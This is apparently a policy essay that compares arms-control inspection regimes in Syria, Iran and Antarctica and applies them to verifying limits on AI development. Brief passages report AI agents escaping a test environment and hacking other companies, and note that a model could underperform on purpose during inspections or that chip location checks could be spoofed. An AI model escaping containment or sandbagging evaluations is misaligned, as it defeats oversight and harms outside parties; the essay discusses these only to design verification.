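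### Naming the culprit in Syria

The dispute with Iran is mostly about what inspectors may see. In Syria, inspectors eventually saw a good deal, but governments fought over what the inspectors were allowed to conclude. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. When reports of gas attacks continued, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them.

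The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 with a joint OPCW and UN team, which blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Fernando Arias, then head of the organization, said of this episode that members of the council "faced disagreements". He may have chosen mild wording because Russia was among the states he was addressing.

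Other governments then took the task to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. Sixty-five of them, a third of the membership, requested a special session, and on June 27, 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to have the staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Russia objected that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council may do so. Supporters could answer that the convention requires its members to ensure compliance, which is difficult if nobody may say who broke the rules. The objection also served Russia's interests, since Russia could veto any decision in the council.

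The new power covered only Syria. Arias told members in 2025 that authority to name perpetrators everywhere had been "out of the question" at the 2018 session, and that they would have to decide on any other country case by case. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that visits to Ukraine confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the battlefield, where the convention forbids its use, but that staff have no mandate to name the user. They also cannot act on their own initiative on allegations from Sudan. A standing inspectorate's claim to treat all states alike is therefore weak when it comes to naming perpetrators, because its members choose whose violations it may attribute.

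#### The dispute over Douma

The most bitter argument concerned an attack on April 7, 2018, in Douma, then a rebel-held town near Damascus. More than 40 people died, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. OPCW inspectors arrived in the country that day but did not reach the scene until April 21. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

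The finding depended partly on two yellow gas cylinders, one lying on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. If aircraft had dropped them, the government was responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft. In May 2019 an internal paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked to the press. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks later published an email in which another inspector protested that managers had edited a draft report in 2018 so that it misrepresented the evidence.

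Russia had said from the start that the attack was staged, and it made full use of the leaks. In January 2020 it held an informal meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. The OPCW responded in February with an investigation that found two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules. Arias said that one had never belonged to the fact-finding mission and that the other had left before most of the analysis took place. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

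That reply did not settle the technical question, because the investigators had looked into the leak, and a person who breaches confidentiality may still be right about the gas cylinders. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which Arias had created after the 2018 vote, gave a better answer in January 2023. It used 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and simulations of how the cylinders fell, and it examined the theory that the scene had been staged. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people.

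Syria and Russia rejected this finding too. It deserves more weight than the 2019 report does on its own, because the team had different staff and outside experts and tested the dissenters' main claim directly. But readers who think that OPCW managers suppressed inconvenient evidence in 2018 may also discount a later report by the same organization.

The OPCW might have limited the damage by publishing the engineer's dissent in 2019 along with its reasons for disagreeing, as many courts do with a minority opinion. Readers could then have compared the arguments without the suspicion that comes with a leak. But if every inspector could attach a dissent, a government with influence over one of them could prevent any finding from looking unanimous.

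#### After Assad

The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 let inspectors check some of their earlier conclusions. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), Arias described the previous 11 years as a time of obstruction. The new authorities let inspectors in. By March 2026, the inspectors had visited 20 of more than 100 suspect locations and obtained over 50,000 pages of documents. Samples from one location contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another had traces that pointed to nerve agents.

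On June 15, 2026, Syria added sites, materials and munitions to its declaration. The Syrian Network for Human Rights says this confirms what OPCW staff had told members for years, that Assad's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that these were the first weapons Syria had destroyed under the program since 2014.

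The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, so its statements alone would prove little. Bombs and nerve agent residues are much harder to fake. They are strong evidence that inspectors were right to doubt the declaration, but do not show who attacked Douma. A January 2026 report on a different attack is more relevant to that question. With access to Syrian territory and official documents, the identification team concluded that a helicopter controlled by an elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped a yellow cylinder of gas on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team had earlier blamed the same unit for Douma. The similarity makes that finding more plausible but does not prove it.

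The new authorities have not cooperated fully. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the organization asked Syria to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said workers had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Arias informed all member states within days, which is some evidence that the staff did not treat Syria leniently, even though many of those states wanted to help its government.

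The members were more flexible. In April 2021 they had suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. According to SNHR, Syria was to regain them once the director-general confirmed that it had completed a list of required steps. On June 29, 2026, 19 of the 26 questions that staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. Ten days later the Executive Council restored the rights anyway, adopting a proposal with 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

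L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) quotes the members' reason for restoring those rights, "a significant change in circumstances". This was sensible, since a government that is opening its predecessor's stores deserves different treatment from one that was hiding them. But the members relaxed a condition they had written themselves, and politics can make them lenient as easily as harsh.

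### The same steps in Antarctica

National observers change where politics enters these steps but do not remove it. A consultative party may put an intelligence officer on its Antarctic team. This could not cause a scandal like UNSCOM's, because the host already assumes that the observers work for their own government and will tell it everything.

Under the Antarctic Treaty, the host has no right to reject an observer, as Iran rejected inspectors in 2023, or to close a building. Politics enters earlier, when countries choose which sites to inspect. A runway, for example, was one reason American officials went to the Ross Sea in 2020.

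A state's choice of which stations to inspect can mislead readers even if every report is true. Suppose ten stations belong to the state's rivals and ten to its friends, and each has three faults that an observer would notice. If the state visits eight of its rivals' stations and two of its friends', it will publish 24 faults for the rivals and six for the friends. A reader who counts faults will think the rivals are four times as careless. The OPCW's random draw prevents this distortion among factories of the same category.

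Once issued, the report has little legal standing. Argentina maintained in the 2017 survey of consultative parties that an inspection's recommendations reflect only the opinion of the party that made them. As the most inspected country, Argentina has an interest in this view, but the treaty supports it, because nobody has to adopt a report or act on it.

The meeting would need consensus to adopt a finding, so an accused state could block one alone if it were a consultative party, as Russia and China are. The governing bodies of international inspectorates decide by vote.

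| Decision | Result | Could the accused have blocked it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW members give staff the power to name perpetrators in Syria, 2018 | 82 to 24 | No |
| OPCW members suspend Syria's rights, 2021 | 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions | No |
| IAEA Board finds Iran in breach, 2025 | 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions | No |
| An Antarctic meeting finds a party in breach | Needs consensus | Yes, if it is a consultative party |

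Courts offer only a partial way around this. Under Article XI of the Antarctic Treaty, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees, so a state accused of building a military base could refuse. But under the Protocol on Environmental Protection, either party to a dispute about the mining ban or an environmental impact assessment can take it to the court or to arbitration if they have not agreed on a procedure within 12 months. A national inspection report could therefore lead to a binding judgment about an illegal mine, but a judgment about a hidden missile would require the accused state's consent.

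There is little evidence on whether anyone follows the recommendations. China submitted a late environmental evaluation after the 2020 American inspection, but this is a weak example because the Protocol already required the evaluation. Sánchez and Njåstad think inspections have helped enforce minimum environmental standards, but this is hard to test because observers seldom return soon enough to see whether a station has improved. In 2019 some parties were wary of a system for tracking inspections.

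The OPCW could tell its members in 2026 that Syria had resolved seven of 26 questions, because its staff had kept the same list open since 2014. That is a poor result for more than a decade's work, but outsiders can see it. An Antarctic host that ignores a recommendation, by contrast, will probably hear nothing more about it unless a government pays for another visit.

### One target or many

A government that wants to influence an international inspectorate can focus on one organization, and often on one person. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the OPCW's first director-general. American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering war. Member states dismissed him by 48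 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labor tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

The head of an inspectorate can come under pressure from his own ambition, even if no one threatens him. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general, a post for which any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. Nothing suggests that this changed what the IAEA reported about Iran, whose case was by then years old. But Iran could raise doubts about Grossi without proving influence, because he needed American support to get the post. A rule that bars an inspectorate's head from seeking such posts while in office would remove the doubt and have few drawbacks.

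No comparable post exists in the Antarctic system. To suppress a finding there, a host would have to win over every government whose observers had seen the evidence. Suppose the host has a 20% chance of getting an inspectorate to drop a true finding, while three national teams visit the site and each government has a 60% chance of keeping quiet for the sake of good relations. If the governments decide independently, all three will keep quiet about 22% of the time (0.6³). That is close to the host's chance with the inspectorate, even though each government alone is much easier to silence. If the three are allies who coordinate, the figure could rise as high as 60%.

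This protection also requires three visits, and most Antarctic stations do not get even one in a typical year. Spreading the power to inspect helps only where several states use it. An inspectorate can protect itself in other ways, such as sending each sample to two laboratories or letting members read the underlying data. Under such rules a government has to corrupt more than one person, though staff can still be pressured.

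Readers of a national observer's report from Antarctica know which government it comes from and can allow for that government's interests, whereas American intelligence used UNSCOM for years before the public found out. But a consultative party does not have to tell anyone when it chooses not to inspect a friendly country's station. By contrast, when Iran kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium, the IAEA reported this to the 35 governments on its Board every quarter.

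## Which model an AI agreement could use

Specialized chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Training a powerful model takes thousands of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. Wasil noted that by 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was looking to the IAEA as a possible model for AI. Calls for outside checks grew in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Fortune (2026) reported afterwards that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed verification of any slowdown, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind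 less cautious rivals. Several kinds of inspector could provide that verification.

### What inspectors would check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that expects AI to kill everyone if development continues on its present course. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods covers how to find out where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for large training runs, and what the finished models can do.

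Counting chips needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately. They could keep a running inventory, as the IAEA does for uranium, adding chips when factories ship them and subtracting chips when operators scrap them.

Chips could also report their own location by replying to a signal from a server, which times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another computer, and MIRI warns that current chips would not stop a well-funded attacker from doing this.

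Negotiators usually express a limit on training as a number of arithmetic operations:

*Operations = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds of training*

If a treaty limited training runs to 10^25 operations, a run at the limit would take about 2,900 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about the speed of a leading 2023 chip. A country with three million such chips could hide enough for that run by leaving 0.1% of them out of its declaration. With a limit of 10^26 operations, it would have to leave out about 1%. A higher limit is therefore easier to verify, but it also allows more powerful models.

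A state could also break the limit with chips it has declared, by claiming that they only run finished models. Inspectors could require data centers to log what their chips do, and then repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and traffic between chips, which reveal less about the content of the work but are easier to disguise.

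Undeclared data centers are harder to deal with. NVIDIA, the leading chip designer, sells cabinets that hold 72 chips each, and the roughly 40 cabinets needed for 2,900 chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites, so watching only the largest would not be enough. It considers the supply chain more promising. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production. A state that can account for more of these chips has fewer it could be using in secret.

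Testing the models is the least developed of the three tasks. A developer could give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses, or a model that performs below its ability during tests. Secure areas on some chips can confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses, but not that the test was good. MIRI finds that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

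### Who would do the checking

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of an AI laboratory, while preparing an international inspectorate for the long term. The great advantage of starting with government oversight is that a government can begin immediately under its own laws, without a treaty, and already has legal power over companies on its territory.

However, the treaties in their data offer little support for this plan. Two-state treaties mostly rely on the parties to inspect each other, whereas this plan relies on governments to inspect their own companies. Beijing would see an American certificate for an American laboratory as a statement by the inspected state. If Washington would issue the certificate in 99% of innocent cases and 90% of guilty ones, it would lower Beijing's suspicion only from 10% to about 9%. Domestic oversight can make companies safer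 and produce records that foreign inspectors could later use, but it can't replace those inspectors.

Harack and colleagues call this kind of arrangement indirect verification when an international agreement relies on it. An international body could judge whether each state had written the agreed rules into its own law, as happens in civil aviation. States could also send experts to review one another's regulators, as they do under the international rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect the inspected state to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets, and the other side to prefer direct inspection because it gives more reliable information. They take no position on whether an agreement needs an international institution, but they consider one especially useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures.

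MIRI proposes "international inspectors", perhaps under an arrangement like START. But START's inspectors were Americans and Russians who worked for their own governments. So "international inspectors" could mean foreign officials or the staff of a new agency, and the proposal would work with either.

Leklem and Maheshwari are much more definite. They want a new inspectorate, organized like the OPCW, with continuous monitoring modeled on the system for the nuclear test ban. A global network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that data center operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked wrong or a member asked for an inspection. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so nobody would have to accuse a powerful state or its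 allies.

No state has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. The automatic trigger is a good answer to that problem, but it could create too much work. Suppose the network watches 1,000 data centers, and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any week. There would be about 52 false alarms a year. If one data center a year broke the rules and the network had an 80% chance of catching it, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine. The inspectorate would therefore have to ask for an explanation first and visit only if the answer was poor. The choice of trigger could also become political, because each state would want a threshold that its own data centers rarely crossed.

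*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, without choosing one inspector for everything. Krawec considers how an AI version of each tool would work, who would want it and how soon it could start, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Who could run it | Krawec's rating |
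|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | Collection of model releases, patents, shipping records and news | Independent researchers, without anyone's consent | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Reports by developers on computing use, incidents and outside audits | The developers | Medium |
| Inventory of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of chips and other hardware at a data center | A central authority with power to demand it | Low |

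The low rating for inventories depends on the assumption that they need a central authority. Two states could exchange them directly, as Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of missiles. The assumption is more reasonable with forty states, because direct exchange would require a company to trust forty governments with its list.

### A data center that neither side controls

The most original proposal in the Oxford Martin report would let a state prove what its chips did without showing anyone the work. It relies on cryptographic commitments, a kind of digital fingerprint. A computer turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.

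Trusted equipment in a Chinese data center, for example, could produce fingerprints of the data passing between groups of chips and send them to the United States during the work. China would later bring the full records to a second data center in a neutral country, where a computer would recalculate the fingerprints. A match would prove that the records were genuine. The computer would then run tests that both governments had approved, such as adding up the operations in each training run, report the results and erase the records. The United States would learn whether China had obeyed the limit but not how it trained the model.

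Both governments would still need people to inspect the equipment. Harack and colleagues see three uses for human inspectors: checking a data center's hardware at the start, checking it again after repairs or a challenge, and making random visits. Nobody could physically examine millions of chips every few months. If checking one chip took ten minutes, one inspector would need about eight years of working time to check a data center with 100,000 chips. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 50 hours, and the sample would have a 95% chance of including an altered chip if 1% had been altered.

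This system does not exist yet. The same report rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It also finds no publicly known, robust solution to some of a neutral data center's security problems. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend heavily on people counting chips and reading logs, so the choice of inspector would matter most in its first years.

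### Doubts about an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil questions whether governments agree enough about the danger to create such an agency. The atomic bombs dropped in 1945 made the risk of nuclear weapons obvious, but experts still argue about whether and when AI will threaten global security. Wasil also notes that the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president. An inspectorate cannot keep a great power in an agreement, which Wasil sees as a reason to aim for a limited period of safe research instead of a permanent ban.

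Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, likes the idea of an "IAEA for AI" but expects less from it than many supporters do. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that the IAEA had good access and a credible staff, and that Iran was bombed anyway. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centers, which cost billions of dollars each, but would find it much harder to monitor the largest thousand. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

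These are strong objections to relying on inspection alone, but they are not reasons to prefer national observers. Americans inspecting Chinese data centers would have the same thousand sites to cover, and their reports could not stop either country from leaving the agreement. Krawec adds that critics usually reject the comparison with the IAEA as a whole organization, which is little evidence about whether a particular tool would work.

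### Checks that exist already

Outsiders already examine AI companies, partly on terms that the companies set. METR, an American nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

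The terms had improved by November. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the missing passages mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Its willingness to disagree publicly makes its agreement about the overall risk easier to believe.

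In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September, before both reviews, that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they are too close to the people they assess, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a workplace with some of them. The November review is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic. It does not answer the objection about authority, because a company that can end an inspection has a power that even Iran does not have under its safeguards agreement.

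Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, whereas METR does so by invitation. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts and fine a company that refuses. It is the closest existing equivalent to an international inspectorate for AI, because it has these powers, acts for 27 states and employs staff who may not take instructions from any of them. But its power comes from controlling access to the European market. A Chinese military laboratory that sells nothing in Europe has no reason to admit it, and the act also exempts military AI.

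### What the companies' leaders propose

In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines American legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators from outside organizations, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. In September Amodei had named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the role to supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

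Amodei's plan for China is much less specific. It calls for the United States to seek coordination on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and it welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. A hotline carries only what one government chooses to report, and the other government cannot use it to check the report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that safety will take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore considers an international deal probably necessary (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If so, evaluators inside American companies would be only half of a verification system, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust them.

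OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on superintelligence, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Neither principle specifies who would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

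OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. The calculation is easy, but a limit based on it would give developers a reason to make their models look worse. An inspector would need test passages that the developer had never seen, and proof that the tested model was the one in use. Both the developer and its rivals would have to trust the inspector.

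### Two possible agreements

The table gives a workable division of tasks for two hypothetical agreements. In the first, the United States and China agree to train no model with more than 10^25 operations. In the second, forty states sign a treaty with the same limit, and only five of them have large data centers.

| Step | Limit between the United States and China | Treaty among 40 states |
|---|---|---|
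| Choosing sites | Each government, within a yearly quota | The inspectorate, by weighted random draw, after an alarm or at a member's request |
| Inspecting | Officials of the other government | Permanent staff, with an observer from any state that makes an accusation |
| Holding data | Both governments receive the fingerprints, and full records go only to a neutral data center | The inspectorate keeps inventories secret and gives all members its results |
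| Judging | Each government, after talks in a joint commission | An elected council, which votes after the staff publish their findings |

#### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments both have chip experts, satellites and money, so an inspectorate would add little capacity. Each would also trust its own officials' reports more than a third party's. New START's yearly inspection quota is a good precedent, because a government can use one of its allotted visits without implying an accusation. Equal quotas might not be fair, however. If American companies declared 300 sites and Chinese companies 100, thirty visits a year to each side would cover 10% of the American sites and 30% of the Chinese ones. The governments could set the quotas in proportion to the number of chips on each side.

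The rest of the world would have less reason to believe these inspectors. An American accusation against China would persuade few governments that did not already suspect China. Tests in the neutral data center would be more convincing, because both sides would have approved them before knowing the result. China could refuse to bring its records there, but the fingerprints would prove that the records existed. The agreement could set a deadline and treat missing it as a violation, so that neither side could block verification by refusing to cooperate.

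Politicization would most likely cause inspections to break down. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and a quarrel over Taiwan could end inspections under an AI agreement just as suddenly. Automatic monitoring would not prevent that, since either government could unplug the equipment, but the other would know within minutes. Harack and colleagues suggest discouraging withdrawal by moving some of each state's chips to neutral countries, so that a state that left the agreement would risk losing them. Neither government is likely to accept this at first, but they could move their chips gradually and in step.

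#### Forty states

Most of the forty parties could not send useful inspectors to a data center, and having every party inspect every other would involve 1,560 pairings. In practice the five states with large data centers would inspect one another, and the other thirty-five would have to decide which of them to believe. Those thirty-five would find a permanent staff that used the same method everywhere more credible. The work is also manageable. If the five states have 200 large data centers, and four inspectors visit each center twice a year for five days, the fieldwork comes to 8,000 inspector-days a year. At the IAEA's rate of about 47 field days per inspector a year, the inspectorate would need about 170 inspectors.

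Inspectors would have less to do in the other thirty-five states. They could rely mainly on customs and electricity records, with occasional visits to confirm that nobody was hiding chips for a larger country. Indirect verification suits these states because they have few secrets and a national regulator can do most of the checking.

The five states would try to control the inspectorate, since they would have the most to hide and would probably pay most of its costs. Their influence would depend heavily on the voting rules. If a council of fifteen needed twelve objections to stop an inspection, the five could not stop one by themselves. If an inspection needed twelve votes in favor, any four of them could block it. But the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that they could not block, and without them the treaty would not cover most of the world's advanced AI development.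 The two countries could keep their own inspections and let the inspectorate visit the same sites, much as ABACC and the IAEA both inspect Brazil and Argentina.

### Protecting secrets from a rival

Opponents of party-on-party inspection fear that a rival's officials would steal the secrets of advanced models. That risk depends on what the inspectors do. An inspector walking through a data center sees cabinets, cables and cooling pipes, and Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that human senses alone would pick up anything highly sensitive. Operators could also use managed access, as chemical plants do, to hide screens and unrelated equipment. Governments that have let rivals measure their missiles could probably accept visits of this kind.

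The risk is much greater if someone has to read code or training records. Nobody can memorize a trained model, which may contain a trillion numbers, but an engineer could remember a new training method that fits in two sentences. A computer's memory can be erased afterward, unlike a person's, so Harack and colleagues would leave most of this work to automated tests and call in human assessors when the tests were not good enough or one side disputed the result.

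Such an assessor would work in a closed building and send out a single answer, yes or no. If nothing else leaves the building, a thousand such answers reveal at most a thousand bits, while a trillion eight-bit numbers contain eight trillion. Afterwards the assessor might have to stay away from AI companies and governments for some years. The report also considers having assessors live in isolation in extreme cases, but describes this as unworkable in most situations.

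International staff would reduce the fear of theft but not remove it, as at the IAEA. The automated tests would be equally safe under either model and equally vulnerable to a flaw in the chips' security. MIRI doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable government.

The list of sites is a secret too. Armed forces that depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are, and Iran's experience after its nuclear sites were bombed gives them more reason for caution. An inspectorate that shared the list with forty governments could be a greater risk to secrecy than a rival's inspectors. The Oxford Martin report suggests putting monitored data centers in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places, but leaves this idea for further research.

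### Paying the inspectors

According to Leklem and Maheshwari, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years, and an AI inspectorate with the same limit would lose people whom companies were eager to hire.

This problem affects both models, because national inspectors are usually paid as civil servants too. A government could borrow engineers from its own companies, but they would then inspect their employers' competitors. A similar conflict of interest among UNSCOM's borrowed experts ended badly.

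Paying all 170 inspectors in the forty-state example $500,000 each would cost $85 million a year. That is about as much as the OPCW's whole budget, but little compared with the billions that a single data center can cost. If companies in the member states bought five million AI chips a year, a charge of $17 per chip would cover the salaries. Most of the inspectors would not need such high pay, since technicians can count chips and check seals. Only the people who design tests and interpret strange results need to be among the best in the field.

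Measures to protect secrets would make those specialists more expensive. If an assessor worked for five years and then could not join an AI company for three, compensating them for three years of a lost $500,000 salary would add $300,000 to each year's pay. Members that refuse to pay this will have to accept less capable assessors or weaker protection for secrets. The obstacle is political, because diplomats rarely like inspectors to earn several times as much as ambassadors.

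### Keeping up with the technology

Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work. Those rules needed updating after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The OPCW's members added such agents to the convention's lists, but the change did not take effect until June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack, longer than the slowest of these AI cycles.

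A fixed limit on training would become outdated in the same way. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations what would have taken 9 × 10^25 at the start. Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but the lower limit would be harder to verify. A run at that limit would need only about 320 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 2,900, so a state could cheat by hiding about 0.01% of its chips.

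An AI agreement could adapt faster if the treaty set out the inspectors' basic rights and left the numbers to a technical annex, which members could change without ratifying the treaty again. The annex could also lower the limit automatically every six months unless members voted to stop it. Two friendly governments could update their rules faster than forty, but if they fell out, either could block every change. If forty states decided by a two-thirds vote, no single state could block a change. How fast a model adapts therefore depends more on its voting rule than on who employs its inspectors.

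Some violations of an AI agreement would happen too quickly for either national observers or international inspectors to catch. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments time to respond. Brundage warns that an important change in an AI system might take hours or even seconds. Only automated monitoring could catch a change that fast, perhaps with AI auditors that read the logs continuously. States would then have to settle who builds the auditors, just as they have had to settle who sends the inspectors. A treaty could let the inspected state, its rival and the inspectorate each run an auditor on the same records in a neutral data center, and publish all three results.
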